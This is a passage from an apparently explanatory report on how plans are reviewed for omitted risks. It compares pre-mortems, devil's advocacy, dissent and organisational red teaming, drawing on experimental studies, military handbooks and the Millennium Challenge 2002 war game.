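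A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk that scored more than 70 on both counted as a "quality risk". The panel scored the recommended changes in a similar way, for creativity and usefulness, and noted which risks matched the rare and serious dangers that the original project had missed. The pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, recommended better changes and were better at finding the missed dangers.

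This result bears directly on omitted risks, and the participants were professionals, but it needs some caution because there were few teams. In teams of four to six, 101 people make between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique, and members of one team influence each other too much to count as separate observations. The abstract of *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation, reports that the pre-mortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests". The wording implies that it was not superior in others, but the abstract doesn't give the total number of tests.

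The definition of a quality risk is also less suited to reviewers, who want to know about any serious risk the proposer left out, creative or not. The missing pharmacy link would probably score well for plausibility but badly for creativity, because a pharmacist would find it obvious. The comparison with the historical dangers avoids this problem.

The two groups of teams used instructions that differed in more than one way, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. The effect may have come from telling people that the plan had failed, or mostly from having them write alone before talking, which an organisation could arrange without asking anyone to imagine a failure.

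### From reasons to better plans

*Premortem light* (2016) tested a shortened pre-mortem with 48 army cadets from a university's officer training corps, who planned and carried out six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used the pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half, so that the researchers could compare each team with itself. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often, made fewer errors and took no longer overall to complete the course.

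Performance is the outcome that matters most, so this small trial deserves more attention than another measurement of confidence. But the challenges were short, and the cadets were checking plans that they were about to carry out themselves and could change without anyone's approval.

Changing a plan is harder after people have become attached to it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that spent a year developing computer games. Early in the year, each team rated its design, ran a pre-mortem and revised the plan. The teams found an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to reduce the risks. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but surprisingly few teams simplified them.

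Judged by the number of reasons for failure that teams listed, the pre-mortem in Roose and colleagues' study looks like a clear success, and it looks almost as good judged by the number of countermeasures. But few teams gave anything up. A team can add a weekly meeting to fix poor communication without losing anything it cares about, but simplifying its game means abandoning some of the ideas that made the team want to build it. The study had no comparison group, so even fewer teams might have cut anything without the pre-mortem. There appears to be no newer trial of pre-mortems with people from 2024 to 2026.

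### The Savannah River record

The Savannah River contractors kept records for almost eight years, and EFCOG analysed 39 of their pre-mortems. The teams identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per session, and the number per session ranged from 11 to 60. A session took about three hours. For ordinary projects, the teams identified and documented a risk roughly every three and a half minutes.

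After the pre-mortem, a project team normally draws up a *risk register*, the official list of risks to track. The team groups the risks from the pre-mortem by project activity, such as design, permits, construction and testing, and then looks for more risks in each one. Of 425 risks that reached the registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and 112 from these later reviews, so EFCOG concludes that pre-mortems identify "the vast majority" of a project's risks.

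The 74% depends heavily on the order of the two searches. Whoever searches first gets credit for all the easy risks, and the second search gets credit only for what is left. Suppose that the pre-mortem and the guided review are equally good, and that each finds a share p of all the risks, independently of the other. The first search finds p. The second also finds p, but only p(1 − p) of that is new. So the share of the combined list that belongs to the first search is:

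p / (p + p(1 − p)) = 1 / (2 − p)

If p is 0.64, this comes to 74%. Two equally good methods that each find 64 of 100 risks would therefore reproduce the Savannah River figure, because the first would add 64 risks to the register and the second would add 23 new ones. If the teams had held the guided review first, it would have received the 74%. Under these assumptions, the first method always gets more than half of the credit, however poor both methods are.

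The pre-mortem might still have been much better than the guided review. To find out, the contractors would have needed a control, such as a set of similar projects that started with the guided review. EFCOG says that other methods produce "a fraction" of the risks in the same time but gives no figures.

These records also don't allow a capture-recapture estimate of the risks that both searches missed. The second search started from the results of the first and added only new risks, so there was no overlap to count. Seeing the first list may also have made it harder for the reviewers to think of other risks, as happens with part-list cues.

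The 313 risks are also far fewer than the 1,232 that people wrote down, partly because only 19 projects had reached the stage at which teams grade the risks in the register. If the 425 risks come from those 19 projects, and their pre-mortems produced an average number of risks per project, people in those sessions listed about 650 risks, and roughly half never reached a register. Some of those may have been duplicates or false alarms. A risk's presence in a register shows only that the project team itself thought it worth tracking.

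EFCOG also compares how serious the risks were and reports the same mix for both searches. Of the pre-mortem risks, 6% were events beyond anyone's control, 13% were high risks, 41% moderate and 40% low. The chart for the later reviews has the same four percentages. That may be a coincidence, or the same chart may have been used twice.

EFCOG offers two explanations for why the later reviews found another 112 risks. The teams knew more because their projects were further along, and the reviews were more focused, with guide lists and standard categories of risk to work through. The second explanation recalls the fault-tree experiments, in which people underrated the branches they could not see. In a pre-mortem, people write down whatever comes to mind, so they can miss permits, which a guided review would have them consider even if nobody was worried about them.

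For these reasons EFCOG advises against making a pre-mortem the only risk assessment. It seems sensible for a reviewer to follow the same order, starting with a pre-mortem before listing any risks, then working through a standard checklist and then the proposer's declared risks.

### Outside reviewers and declared lists

Klein designed the pre-mortem for the team that made the plan. The project manager reads out the first reason for the imagined failure and later decides what to change. The proposers are therefore reviewing their own plan. They bring their knowledge to the review, but also their blind spots and interests.

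External reviewers have also used the pre-mortem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, describe an external red team that Miller led from 2002 to 2007 to review military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. They write that in a couple of dozen reviews, the pre-mortem always taught both the red team and the concept's sponsors something new. This is testimony from people who ran the sessions, with no comparison and no count of what participants learned.

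It also can't be checked against documents, because Miller and Rosenblum ran pre-mortems in government quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. They feared that opponents of a plan would quote the results against it, that someone would leak them, or that participants would use the exercise to water the plan down. Their precaution probably made people more candid, but it would not suit an approver who later has to show which risks the reviewers raised and what the proposer did about them.

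In the tobacco cessation project, researchers presented a draft procedure for helping patients stop smoking and asked participants to imagine that it had failed at their own clinics. This made good use of the participants' local knowledge. They wrote down reasons for the failure and then looked for solutions, but the description doesn't mention a list of declared risks to compare those reasons with.

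Of the controlled trials, the torpedo experiment comes closest to testing outside review, because the teams had not written the plan and the panel could check the risks they identified against dangers that people had actually missed. The flu and password experiments also used plans that the students had not written, but their main results concern confidence. None of these studies had outside reviewers run a pre-mortem and then compare their findings with the proposer's declared risks, and apparently no published trial has.

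Researchers have tested other methods in a related way. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, used two structured techniques to find hazards in a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. They compared the two sets of risks with each other and with risks that retrospective methods had identified. The same design would work for pre-mortems.

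Such a trial could start with old plans whose omitted risks have since come to light. One group of reviewers would read the declared risks first, a second would list what might go wrong before reading them, and a third would be told that the plan had failed and explain why before reading them. Comparing the first two groups would show how much it helps to list risks before seeing the declared ones, and comparing the last two would show whether imagining the failure adds anything. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as valid omitted risks, and include some plans that went well, because reviewers who are told that a plan failed can always find a reason.

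## Devil's advocacy: assigned objections and sincere disagreement

In 1587 the Catholic Church began having an official, formally titled the promoter of the faith, argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. According to Varol (2018), people came to call this official the devil's advocate because the opposing official was the God's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church dropped the traditional role in 1983, when it simplified the route to sainthood.

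In a pre-mortem, everyone in the room looks for faults, whereas in devil's advocacy an appointed critic does. In a related method, *dialectical inquiry*, reviewers set the plan against a counterplan built on opposite assumptions and then debate the two. The management researcher Richard Cosier saw the counterplan as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, which does not require one. He thought a devil's advocate might be able to bring a plan's assumptions to light without it.

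### Both methods at the hospital

Suppose the hospital manager appoints someone from the finance department as devil's advocate for the weekend migration. The advocate reads the plan and objects in writing that nobody has shown the old records can be restored in the time available, and that the plan doesn't name who would decide to turn back. The advocate doesn't have to believe that either problem is fatal, or to suggest anything better. The planners reply, and the manager decides.

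In dialectical inquiry, the reviewers write down the plan's assumptions, such as that no other systems depend on the appointment system and that a quiet weekend is the safest time to replace it. Then they assume the opposite. If other systems do depend on it, and a quiet weekend is dangerous because nobody is there to notice faults, it makes more sense to move one clinic at a time on weekdays while the old system keeps running. One side argues for the weekend replacement and the other for the gradual move.

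Reversing "the system stands alone" leads directly to asking which other systems use the appointments, and so to the pharmacy. The counterplan also helps, because anyone working out how to run two systems side by side soon has to ask which one sends the reminders, and the weekend plan has the same problem.

But reviewers can reverse only the assumptions they have noticed. Devil's advocacy has a different weakness because a critique starts from the plan's text. An advocate who skips the blind first pass may never find any risks beyond the six declared ones.

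### Comparisons with groups that nobody challenged

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students analyse a business case. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest used consensus, in which members talk until they reach a decision they can all accept. Judges rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both methods of structured conflict beat consensus on both ratings, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But students in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

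The rating of assumptions is the most useful of these results for a reviewer, because a false assumption often hides a risk. Once somebody writes down an assumption such as "no other system reads the appointments", others can check it. The students' lower satisfaction matters in practice because a team that disliked one review may avoid the next, but it isn't evidence against the methods' accuracy.

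Experienced managers seem to benefit as well. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers and found that both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus. The managers also re-examined their assumptions more. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This suggests that arguing drew out abilities that ordinary discussion left unused.

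Other researchers instead compared devil's advocacy with the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation and nobody challenges it. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using either the expert approach or dialectical inquiry. However, *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* describes an experiment with 72 undergraduates in which devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus did not differ significantly in decision quality, conflict or commitment to the decision. But 72 students in groups of six make only 12 groups, or about four per method, so only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

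Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in two meta-analyses. The first, published in 1989, found neither method superior to the other. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite the second, from 1990, and one other review for the conclusion that both methods improve group decisions. They caution that the methods also give a discussion more structure, which might account for some of the gain.

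Researchers have argued for decades about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Richard Mason's original work on dialectical inquiry. Case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The difference may be partly due to how the experimenters set up the methods. Cosier and Schwenk (1980), for example, had 96 business students predict price-to-earnings ratios using a plan alone, a plan and a counterplan, or a plan and a critique. Chanin and Shapiro objected that such experiments reduce dialectical inquiry to two written proposals and leave out the critique. Case studies, however, can't show what the managers would have decided without the method.

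### When everyone knows that the critic is playing a part

The main objection to devil's advocacy is that people discount a critic who is only playing a part. Nemeth had doubted the method for years before she began testing it in a study with three graduate students in 1998.

Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands ranging from $1 to $75,000 up to over $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. Each then read arguments that appeared to come from the other three but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had asked the dissenter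 to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of others' comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced a sincere dissenter. Psychologists call this *bolstering*. Nemeth concludes that appointing a devil's advocate seems to do the opposite of what its users intend. But the article reports the bolstering result only as a comparison with sincere dissent, so it doesn't establish that an appointed critic is worse than no critic.

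In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether it helps if the advocate believes the objections. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenter typed dissenting comments from a script. In one version the accomplice simply disagreed. In the others the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the participants either knew that the accomplice agreed with the majority, knew that the accomplice held the dissenting view, or did not know the accomplice's own view. Everyone then listed as many solutions as they could.

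Only sincere dissent led participants to come up with more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, even the one who everybody knew believed what they were arguing. That advocate and the sincere dissenter held the same view and used the same words, and differed only in that the experimenter had asked the advocate to object.

Nemeth suggests that someone playing a role shows no courage or conviction, and that people engage less with someone they can't hope to persuade. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth compares sincere disagreement to a smack on the head that makes people rethink. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a hospital manager who learns that a receptionist thinks the weekend move is a mistake may lose the benefit of a sincere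 opponent by appointing the receptionist official devil's advocate.

*Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019) restates the conclusion that dissent should be authentic. But Nemeth is also an author of both experiments, so it adds little independent support. Studies by a group of German psychologists provide more.

### Real differences of opinion

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured *biased information seeking*, the tendency to look for information that supports the option one already favours. Real disagreement prevented this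 bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did, apparently in part because it made the groups less confident.

Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy reduces biased information seeking, but less than genuine dissent does. They also found that the bias was stronger in groups with a directive leader. At the hospital, a manager who likes the plan might ask the software supplier for the names of satisfied customers but not ask which migrations went wrong.

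The same researchers also studied plans already under way. *Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. If half the hospital's records haven't moved by Sunday afternoon, engineers who have worked all weekend will be inclined to press on, and by evening they can no longer turn back. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation fell in groups that had real differences of opinion and also used a devil's advocate. So the two may work better together than either alone, perhaps because the formal role makes it easier for people who already disagree to say so.

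### Facts that nobody holds alone

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's experiment comes closer to the problem of omitted risks. It used a *hidden profile*, a task in which the facts that point to the best option are scattered among a group's members, so nobody can identify that option alone. In a 1985 study of such a task by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were scattered.

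In the later experiment, groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten attributes. Candidate C was clearly the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each student read only six attributes per candidate. All three read the same four good points about each rival, and the researchers split the rival's six bad points among them, two each. For candidate C, all three read the three bad points and one good one, and the researchers split the other six good points among them, two each. So each student saw four good points and two bad ones for each rival, but three of each for C. In preliminary tests, 87% of people with all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of people with one student's share.

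The students stated their preferences before the discussion, and the researchers used these preferences to form the groups. They also ran some groups in which every member had all the facts.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Preferred different candidates, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
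| Preferred different candidates, one of them the best | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member of the group was wrong. Groups whose members disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group mentioned no facts. Its members compared their preferences, found that they matched and stopped. The groups that disagreed also talked more about candidate C, which accounted statistically for their better choices.

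A single supporter of candidate C had more influence than one vote in three would give them. These supporters had no more information than anyone else and couldn't prove they were right, but their groups discussed C for longer, so more of C's good points came out.

The rollback deadline is a small example of a hidden profile. An engineer knows that the option to return to the old system ends on Sunday evening, and a receptionist knows that nobody will use the new system until Monday morning. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean that the option ends before anyone has used the new system. If both people like the plan, they could easily approve it without mentioning either fact. But if the receptionist would rather move one clinic at a time, each has a reason to explain what happens over a weekend in their own job, and both facts are more likely to come up.

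This experiment has several limitations. The gap between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and when everybody in a group preferred a wrong candidate, three-quarters of the groups that disagreed still chose a wrong one. The students also knew that one candidate was clearly best and that each of them held facts the others lacked, whereas people who approve a plan are given no such information. And because the researchers could not control who would prefer candidate C, the students who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

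Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 and did not find it. Only 12% of the groups they set up to disagree chose the best option, compared with 24% of those set up to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, and at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of preferences.

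Getting people to share more facts may not improve their decisions. Klocke (2007) found that groups given exercises to counter biases in how people discuss information discussed more of it but made no better decisions, whereas real differences of opinion did improve decisions in groups that had no exercise. Somebody also has to put the facts together. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, studied 48 groups of four students and found that disagreement helped members distinguish more perspectives, while going back over the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives. At the hospital, going back over the discussion could help someone notice the order of the Sunday evening and Monday morning events.

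### What an appointed critic can still offer

Defenders of devil's advocacy can reply that a manager can tell someone to argue against a plan, but not to believe the arguments. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recognise that an organisation can choose people for their disagreement only if it can decide who sits in the group and knows their preferences in advance. A management board that makes many decisions together therefore needs a substitute. People who disagree may also keep quiet, and if they speak up, the meeting takes longer and the group may become less cohesive. An advocate is easier to arrange, because the manager can give the role to a colleague, to a permanent office of the kind some intelligence agencies have set up, or to an AI model.

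For many organisations, the realistic alternative to an appointed critic is no critic. The evidence comparing the two is mixed but leans in favour of appointing one. Devil's advocacy reduced biased information seeking, and in most of the management experiments it led to better decisions than consensus or an unchallenged recommendation. In Nemeth's second experiment, though, appointed critics did not lead people to think of more solutions. Varol sums up the research as showing little meaningful difference in original thinking between groups with an appointed advocate and groups with no dissenter.

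These results conflict less than they appear to, because Nemeth measured what individuals thought of after reading a fixed script, whereas the management researchers judged what groups decided after a structured argument. An appointed critic may improve a group's decision by raising objections that the group has to answer, even if the critic does little to make other people more inventive.

A third option is to choose a reviewer who already has a different view. The Catholic Church did this after it gave up the traditional devil's advocate. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that hearing it still improved the Church's scrutiny, but offers no evidence.

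The difference of opinion has to be about the decision at hand. Nemeth points out that a president's cabinet can be mixed in sex and ethnicity and still consist of people chosen for loyalty and similar opinions. For the hospital's migration, a useful choice might be a ward manager who lived through a bad migration elsewhere. Nemeth's second experiment suggests asking this person for an honest opinion instead of giving them a role to play. It also makes sense to ask what other reasons the person might have for objecting, since someone who hopes to sell the hospital a rival system can disagree sincerely and still have a financial interest in the decision.

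Organisations can also ask the appointed critic to do more work. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, once the staff have decided to buy a stock, someone must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth's opinion, which isn't based on a test, is that this is about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. It does give the critic time to look things up, which they couldn't do if they had to improvise for ten minutes in a meeting.

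### From choosing options to finding risks

None of these experimenters gave reviewers a plan with known omissions and counted how many the reviewers found. Most studied choices between options, such as candidates, investments or levels of compensation. The ratings of assumptions are the closest to a count of omitted risks. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite an experiment by Williams and Taormina (1993) in which groups with dissent were less likely to underestimate risks, but judging the size of a risk is different from discovering one.

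An approver learns nothing from the mere fact that a devil's advocate objects, because a devil's advocate objects to every plan, good or bad. A sincere reviewer objects selectively, so the fact of an objection is itself evidence. Suppose that a quarter of plans have a serious flaw, and that a sincere reviewer objects to 60% of those and to 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, the reviewer objects to 15 of the 25 flawed ones and 15 of the 75 sound ones. An objection therefore raises the chance of a serious flaw from 25% to 50%, even before the approver reads it.

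To this extent, it is reasonable to discount a devil's advocate. But this reasoning doesn't explain why Nemeth's participants got so little from the advocate they knew to be sincere. It also applies only to the fact that someone objected, not to the content of the objection, which is what a reviewer looking for omitted risks has to offer.

Nemeth and colleagues had every dissenter use the same arguments to isolate the effect of sincerity. In a real review, an opponent of the plan and an appointed critic would probably find different things. The opponent may have been thinking about the plan for weeks and know a great deal about one part of it, but may also keep returning to one grievance. The appointed critic starts with less knowledge and perhaps with fewer fixed ideas. Experiments in which every critic uses the same arguments can't show which kind of critic would find more valid omitted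 risks or raise fewer false alarms.

Discounting should also do less damage when the objection is a factual claim that someone can check. How much an injured person deserves for pain and suffering is a matter of judgment, and it is easy to set aside an opinion that nobody present holds. If the hospital's advocate writes that the pharmacy takes its list from the old system, one telephone call can establish whether that is true, whoever says it. If the advocate writes instead that the timetable is reckless, the planners can dismiss the objection as part of the assigned role. A manager who appoints a devil's advocate could therefore ask for objections that somebody can confirm or refute before Friday, and name the person who will check them.

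## Red teaming: a separate team examines the plan

A red team can bring wider knowledge to a plan than a single devil's advocate, because its members can include, for example, a pharmacist, a night nurse and a database engineer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes a red team as a group that an organisation forms to subject its "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". Many people know the term in a narrower sense, from soldiers who play the enemy in an exercise or hackers whom a company pays to break into its network.

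### Three jobs with one name

During the Cold War, red teaming meant looking at a conflict from the enemy's side. Kardos and Dexter (2017), in *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, describe how it grew into an umbrella term for a much wider range of activities. Most of them involve one of three jobs:

- *Playing the adversary.* The team works out what an opponent would do and, in a war game, makes the opponent's moves. The Ministry of Defence calls such a team a *red cell* and warns that people often confuse it with a red team.
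- *Attacking a system.* The team tries to break something that already exists, such as a computer network, and reports how it got in.
- *Criticising a plan.* The team examines the plan's assumptions and reasoning, whether or not anyone wants the plan to fail.

At the hospital, a team playing the adversary might point out that a criminal gang would choose this weekend to attack, while the IT staff are busy with the migration. A team attacking the new system might get in with a password that the supplier never changed. A team criticising the plan would ask what has to be true for the weekend to go well, and might find that the plan depends on no other system using the appointments.

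Criticizing the plan is the most direct way to look for omitted risks, because it can cover any cause of failure. Playing the adversary reveals only the risks that an opponent creates, and the pharmacy link could fail without being attacked. Testers can attack a system only once it exists, which is often too late to affect the plan's approval. Such an attack does produce unusually firm evidence, though, because a tester who gets in has shown that the risk is real, and no panel has to rate its plausibility.

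Gerber's *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between war games and red teaming. A plan can do well against a simulated enemy and still rest on false assumptions about allies, supplies or politics. An approver who hears that a red team has looked at a plan should therefore ask whether the team played the enemy or tested the plan's assumptions.

### Who sits on the team and when it starts

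In the British procedure, a review starts with a *sponsor*, who sets the question and scope and gives the team its authority. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers to assemble a team for a particular plan rather than keep a standing one. It recommends four to eight people, ideally six, because smaller teams lack variety and larger ones are hard to run. Some should be experts in the plan's subject, who can check the technical details. Others should be good analytical thinkers who don't know the subject and so may question what the experts take for granted.

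The hospital's pharmacist fits neither description very well, so a sponsor could follow this advice and still leave the pharmacist out.

The US Army has taught a different arrangement, in which the red team belongs to the commander's staff and joins when the order to plan arrives. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012), from the Army's former red team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, recommends this early start so that planners don't have to revisit finished work. The team challenges assumptions while the staff analyse the mission, looks for indirect consequences while they develop options, and checks that their war game treats the enemy realistically. Its members mostly stay in the background and avoid briefing in open meetings.

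The Army team also starts collecting its own information about the situation when it arrives, before there is a plan to read. This is close to a blind first pass, although the school recommends it for other reasons. A British-style team that arrives later starts with the planners' finished account. But the Army team spends weeks with the planners and may come to think as they do, a danger the school acknowledges.

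### Checking assumptions

The British *assumptions review* has five steps:

1. Take a written description of the plan, or write one that covers the present situation, its causes and the possible outcomes.
2. Mark every assumption that the planners state.
3. Mark the assumptions that they rely on without stating. Phrases such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown" often give these away.
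4. For each one, ask how confident the team is in it and on what evidence, whether it used to be true but no longer is, when it might fail, and what would then happen to the plan.
5. Rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported.

The planners must then re-examine the unsupported assumptions and change the plan to limit the damage if any prove false. Assumptions with caveats need more investigation or monitoring.

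Suppose the hospital's plan contains the sentence "Users typically report corrupted records within an hour." The team notices the word "typically" and asks when this has been true. Learning that it has been true on weekdays, when people are using the records, leads the team towards the problem with the rollback deadline.

The same review would probably miss the pharmacy link, because the plan has no sentence about other systems for the reviewers to mark. Looking for telltale phrases reveals only assumptions that the planners have partly expressed.

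*Stakeholder mapping*, another technique in the British handbook, starts outside the plan's text, with a list of everyone who could affect the plan or be affected by it. The list may have 20 or 30 names, and a hospital's would very likely include the pharmacy. The team then keeps only those with the most power to help or hinder the plan. The pharmacy has little power over a database migration, so this step could easily remove it. The shortlist suits planners who want to win support, but a reviewer looking for omitted risks should work through the full list.

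### Building alternative accounts

Red teams also develop rival explanations and futures. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, they draw a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. They rank the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies first.

The team can explore an uncertain future by choosing the two factors that matter most, picking two opposite conditions for each, and combining them into four possible situations. For the hospital, one factor might be whether the move finishes on time or overruns, and the other whether faults appear at once or on Monday. Finishing on time and finding the faults on Monday could be worse than the more obvious danger of an overrun, because nobody would have had a reason to keep the old system running.

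### Reporting to the commander

A British red team gives its sponsor a written report, a briefing or both, and normally also shares its findings with the planners. In the Army procedure, the team first tries to settle each point with the planner concerned. If the planner dismisses something the team leader considers critical to the mission, the leader takes it to the planner's superior, then to the chief of staff and finally to the commander.

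According to the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a red team is best judged by whether the staff produce a better plan, and it doesn't normally write a separate document. This is probably good for relations with the planners, but it means the commander may never learn which risks they had left out, and researchers have little to count. When a commander commissions a separate critical review, the team writes a full report covering assumptions, methods, options, criteria and conclusions. Unless told otherwise, it gives the report only to whoever asked for it.

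### How this differs from a planning team's pre-mortem

Planners who run a pre-mortem may be reluctant to mention the weak points they know about. A red team has little reason to hold back, but it may not know where to look. It also costs more than a pre-mortem, because an organisation has to find, brief and manage the team. The planners may resent it too, and the UK Ministry of Defence adds that an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team for "hatchet jobs" on plans the sponsor dislikes.

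A red team can run a pre-mortem too. The British version adds a useful step to Klein's procedure: for each cause of the imagined failure, the team asks what would have brought it about, and keeps going until it reaches an action or decision in the plan. At the hospital, the chain might run backwards like this:

- The hospital returns to paper because the new system holds corrupted records.
- The staff cannot restore the old system, because the option to roll back has ended.
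- The option ended on Sunday evening, because the plan set that deadline.

The last link is something an approver can change.

Because formal red teams are slow to set up, the Ministry's 2021 edition puts more emphasis on a "red team mindset", in which people apply quick versions of the techniques to their own daily work. This takes fewer resources and may well catch some lapses of attention, but it removes the separation between planner and reviewer.

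### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about a red team concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that Congress ordered and the US military ran in July and August 2002 to test a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, in a mix of live manoeuvres and computer simulation. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. The American side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

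When Blue sent Red an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming. Red sent messages by motorcycle courier, so Blue's electronic surveillance had little to intercept, and used small boats to find Blue's fleet. It then fired more cruise missiles than the ships' defences could handle, sinking sixteen warships in the simulation. *Millennium Challenge 2002*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that Blue had not anticipated Red's tactics. Blue had apparently assumed that it would decide when the fighting began.

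The organisers suspended the game, restored Blue's ships and started again under tighter rules. Red reportedly had to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them, and was not allowed to fire on the aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore. Blue won, and Van Riper called the exercise "rigged".

Vice Admiral Marty Mayer defended the exercise, saying Van Riper had been free to act in some parts and constrained in others so that the experiment and certain pieces of the exercise could go ahead. Captain John Carman, a spokesman for the command, said the game had validated all the main concepts. But according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained Red's free play in a way that gave Blue the victory. The encyclopedia article quotes an admission that the constraints reached "the point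 where the end state was scripted".

Critics have been much harsher. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the exercise corrupted. Anderson, who had been a member of the red team, and Dilegge use it in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) to teach students how not to run a war game. Van Riper's own criticisms, in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), go back to the planning documents, which defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. "Revision" could cover a great deal, but the definition did not list abandoning the concept as a successful result.

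It was reasonable to restart the exercise, since sending thousands of people home after one simulated missile strike would have been wasteful and another round could teach them something else. The mistake was to restrict Red and also claim that the exercise had validated the concept. If Blue was bound to win whether or not the concept was sound, Blue's victory is no evidence that it was sound. The later rounds could still serve as a rehearsal for landing troops. A hospital manager could likewise tell reviewers to assume that someone has fixed the pharmacy link and to keep looking for other problems, provided that the report still lists the problem with the link and nobody presents the rest of the review as approval of the original plan.

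The simulation relied on its designers' assumptions about missiles and defences, which may be wrong, so Red's success did not prove that a real fleet would sink. But the strike may well have revealed a risk that the plan left out, and the sensible response was to investigate whether a real salvo could overwhelm real ships. The journalist who obtained the after-action report, eleven years after requesting it, wrote that its findings foreshadowed the problems America faced in Iraq from 2003. That can be true only in a general sense, since Iraq sank no American warships.

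In 2012 the Army's red team school advised teams to ask who umpires a war game, whether the enemy fights realistically, and whether the planners are wishing away the enemy's capabilities.

### Results on real plans

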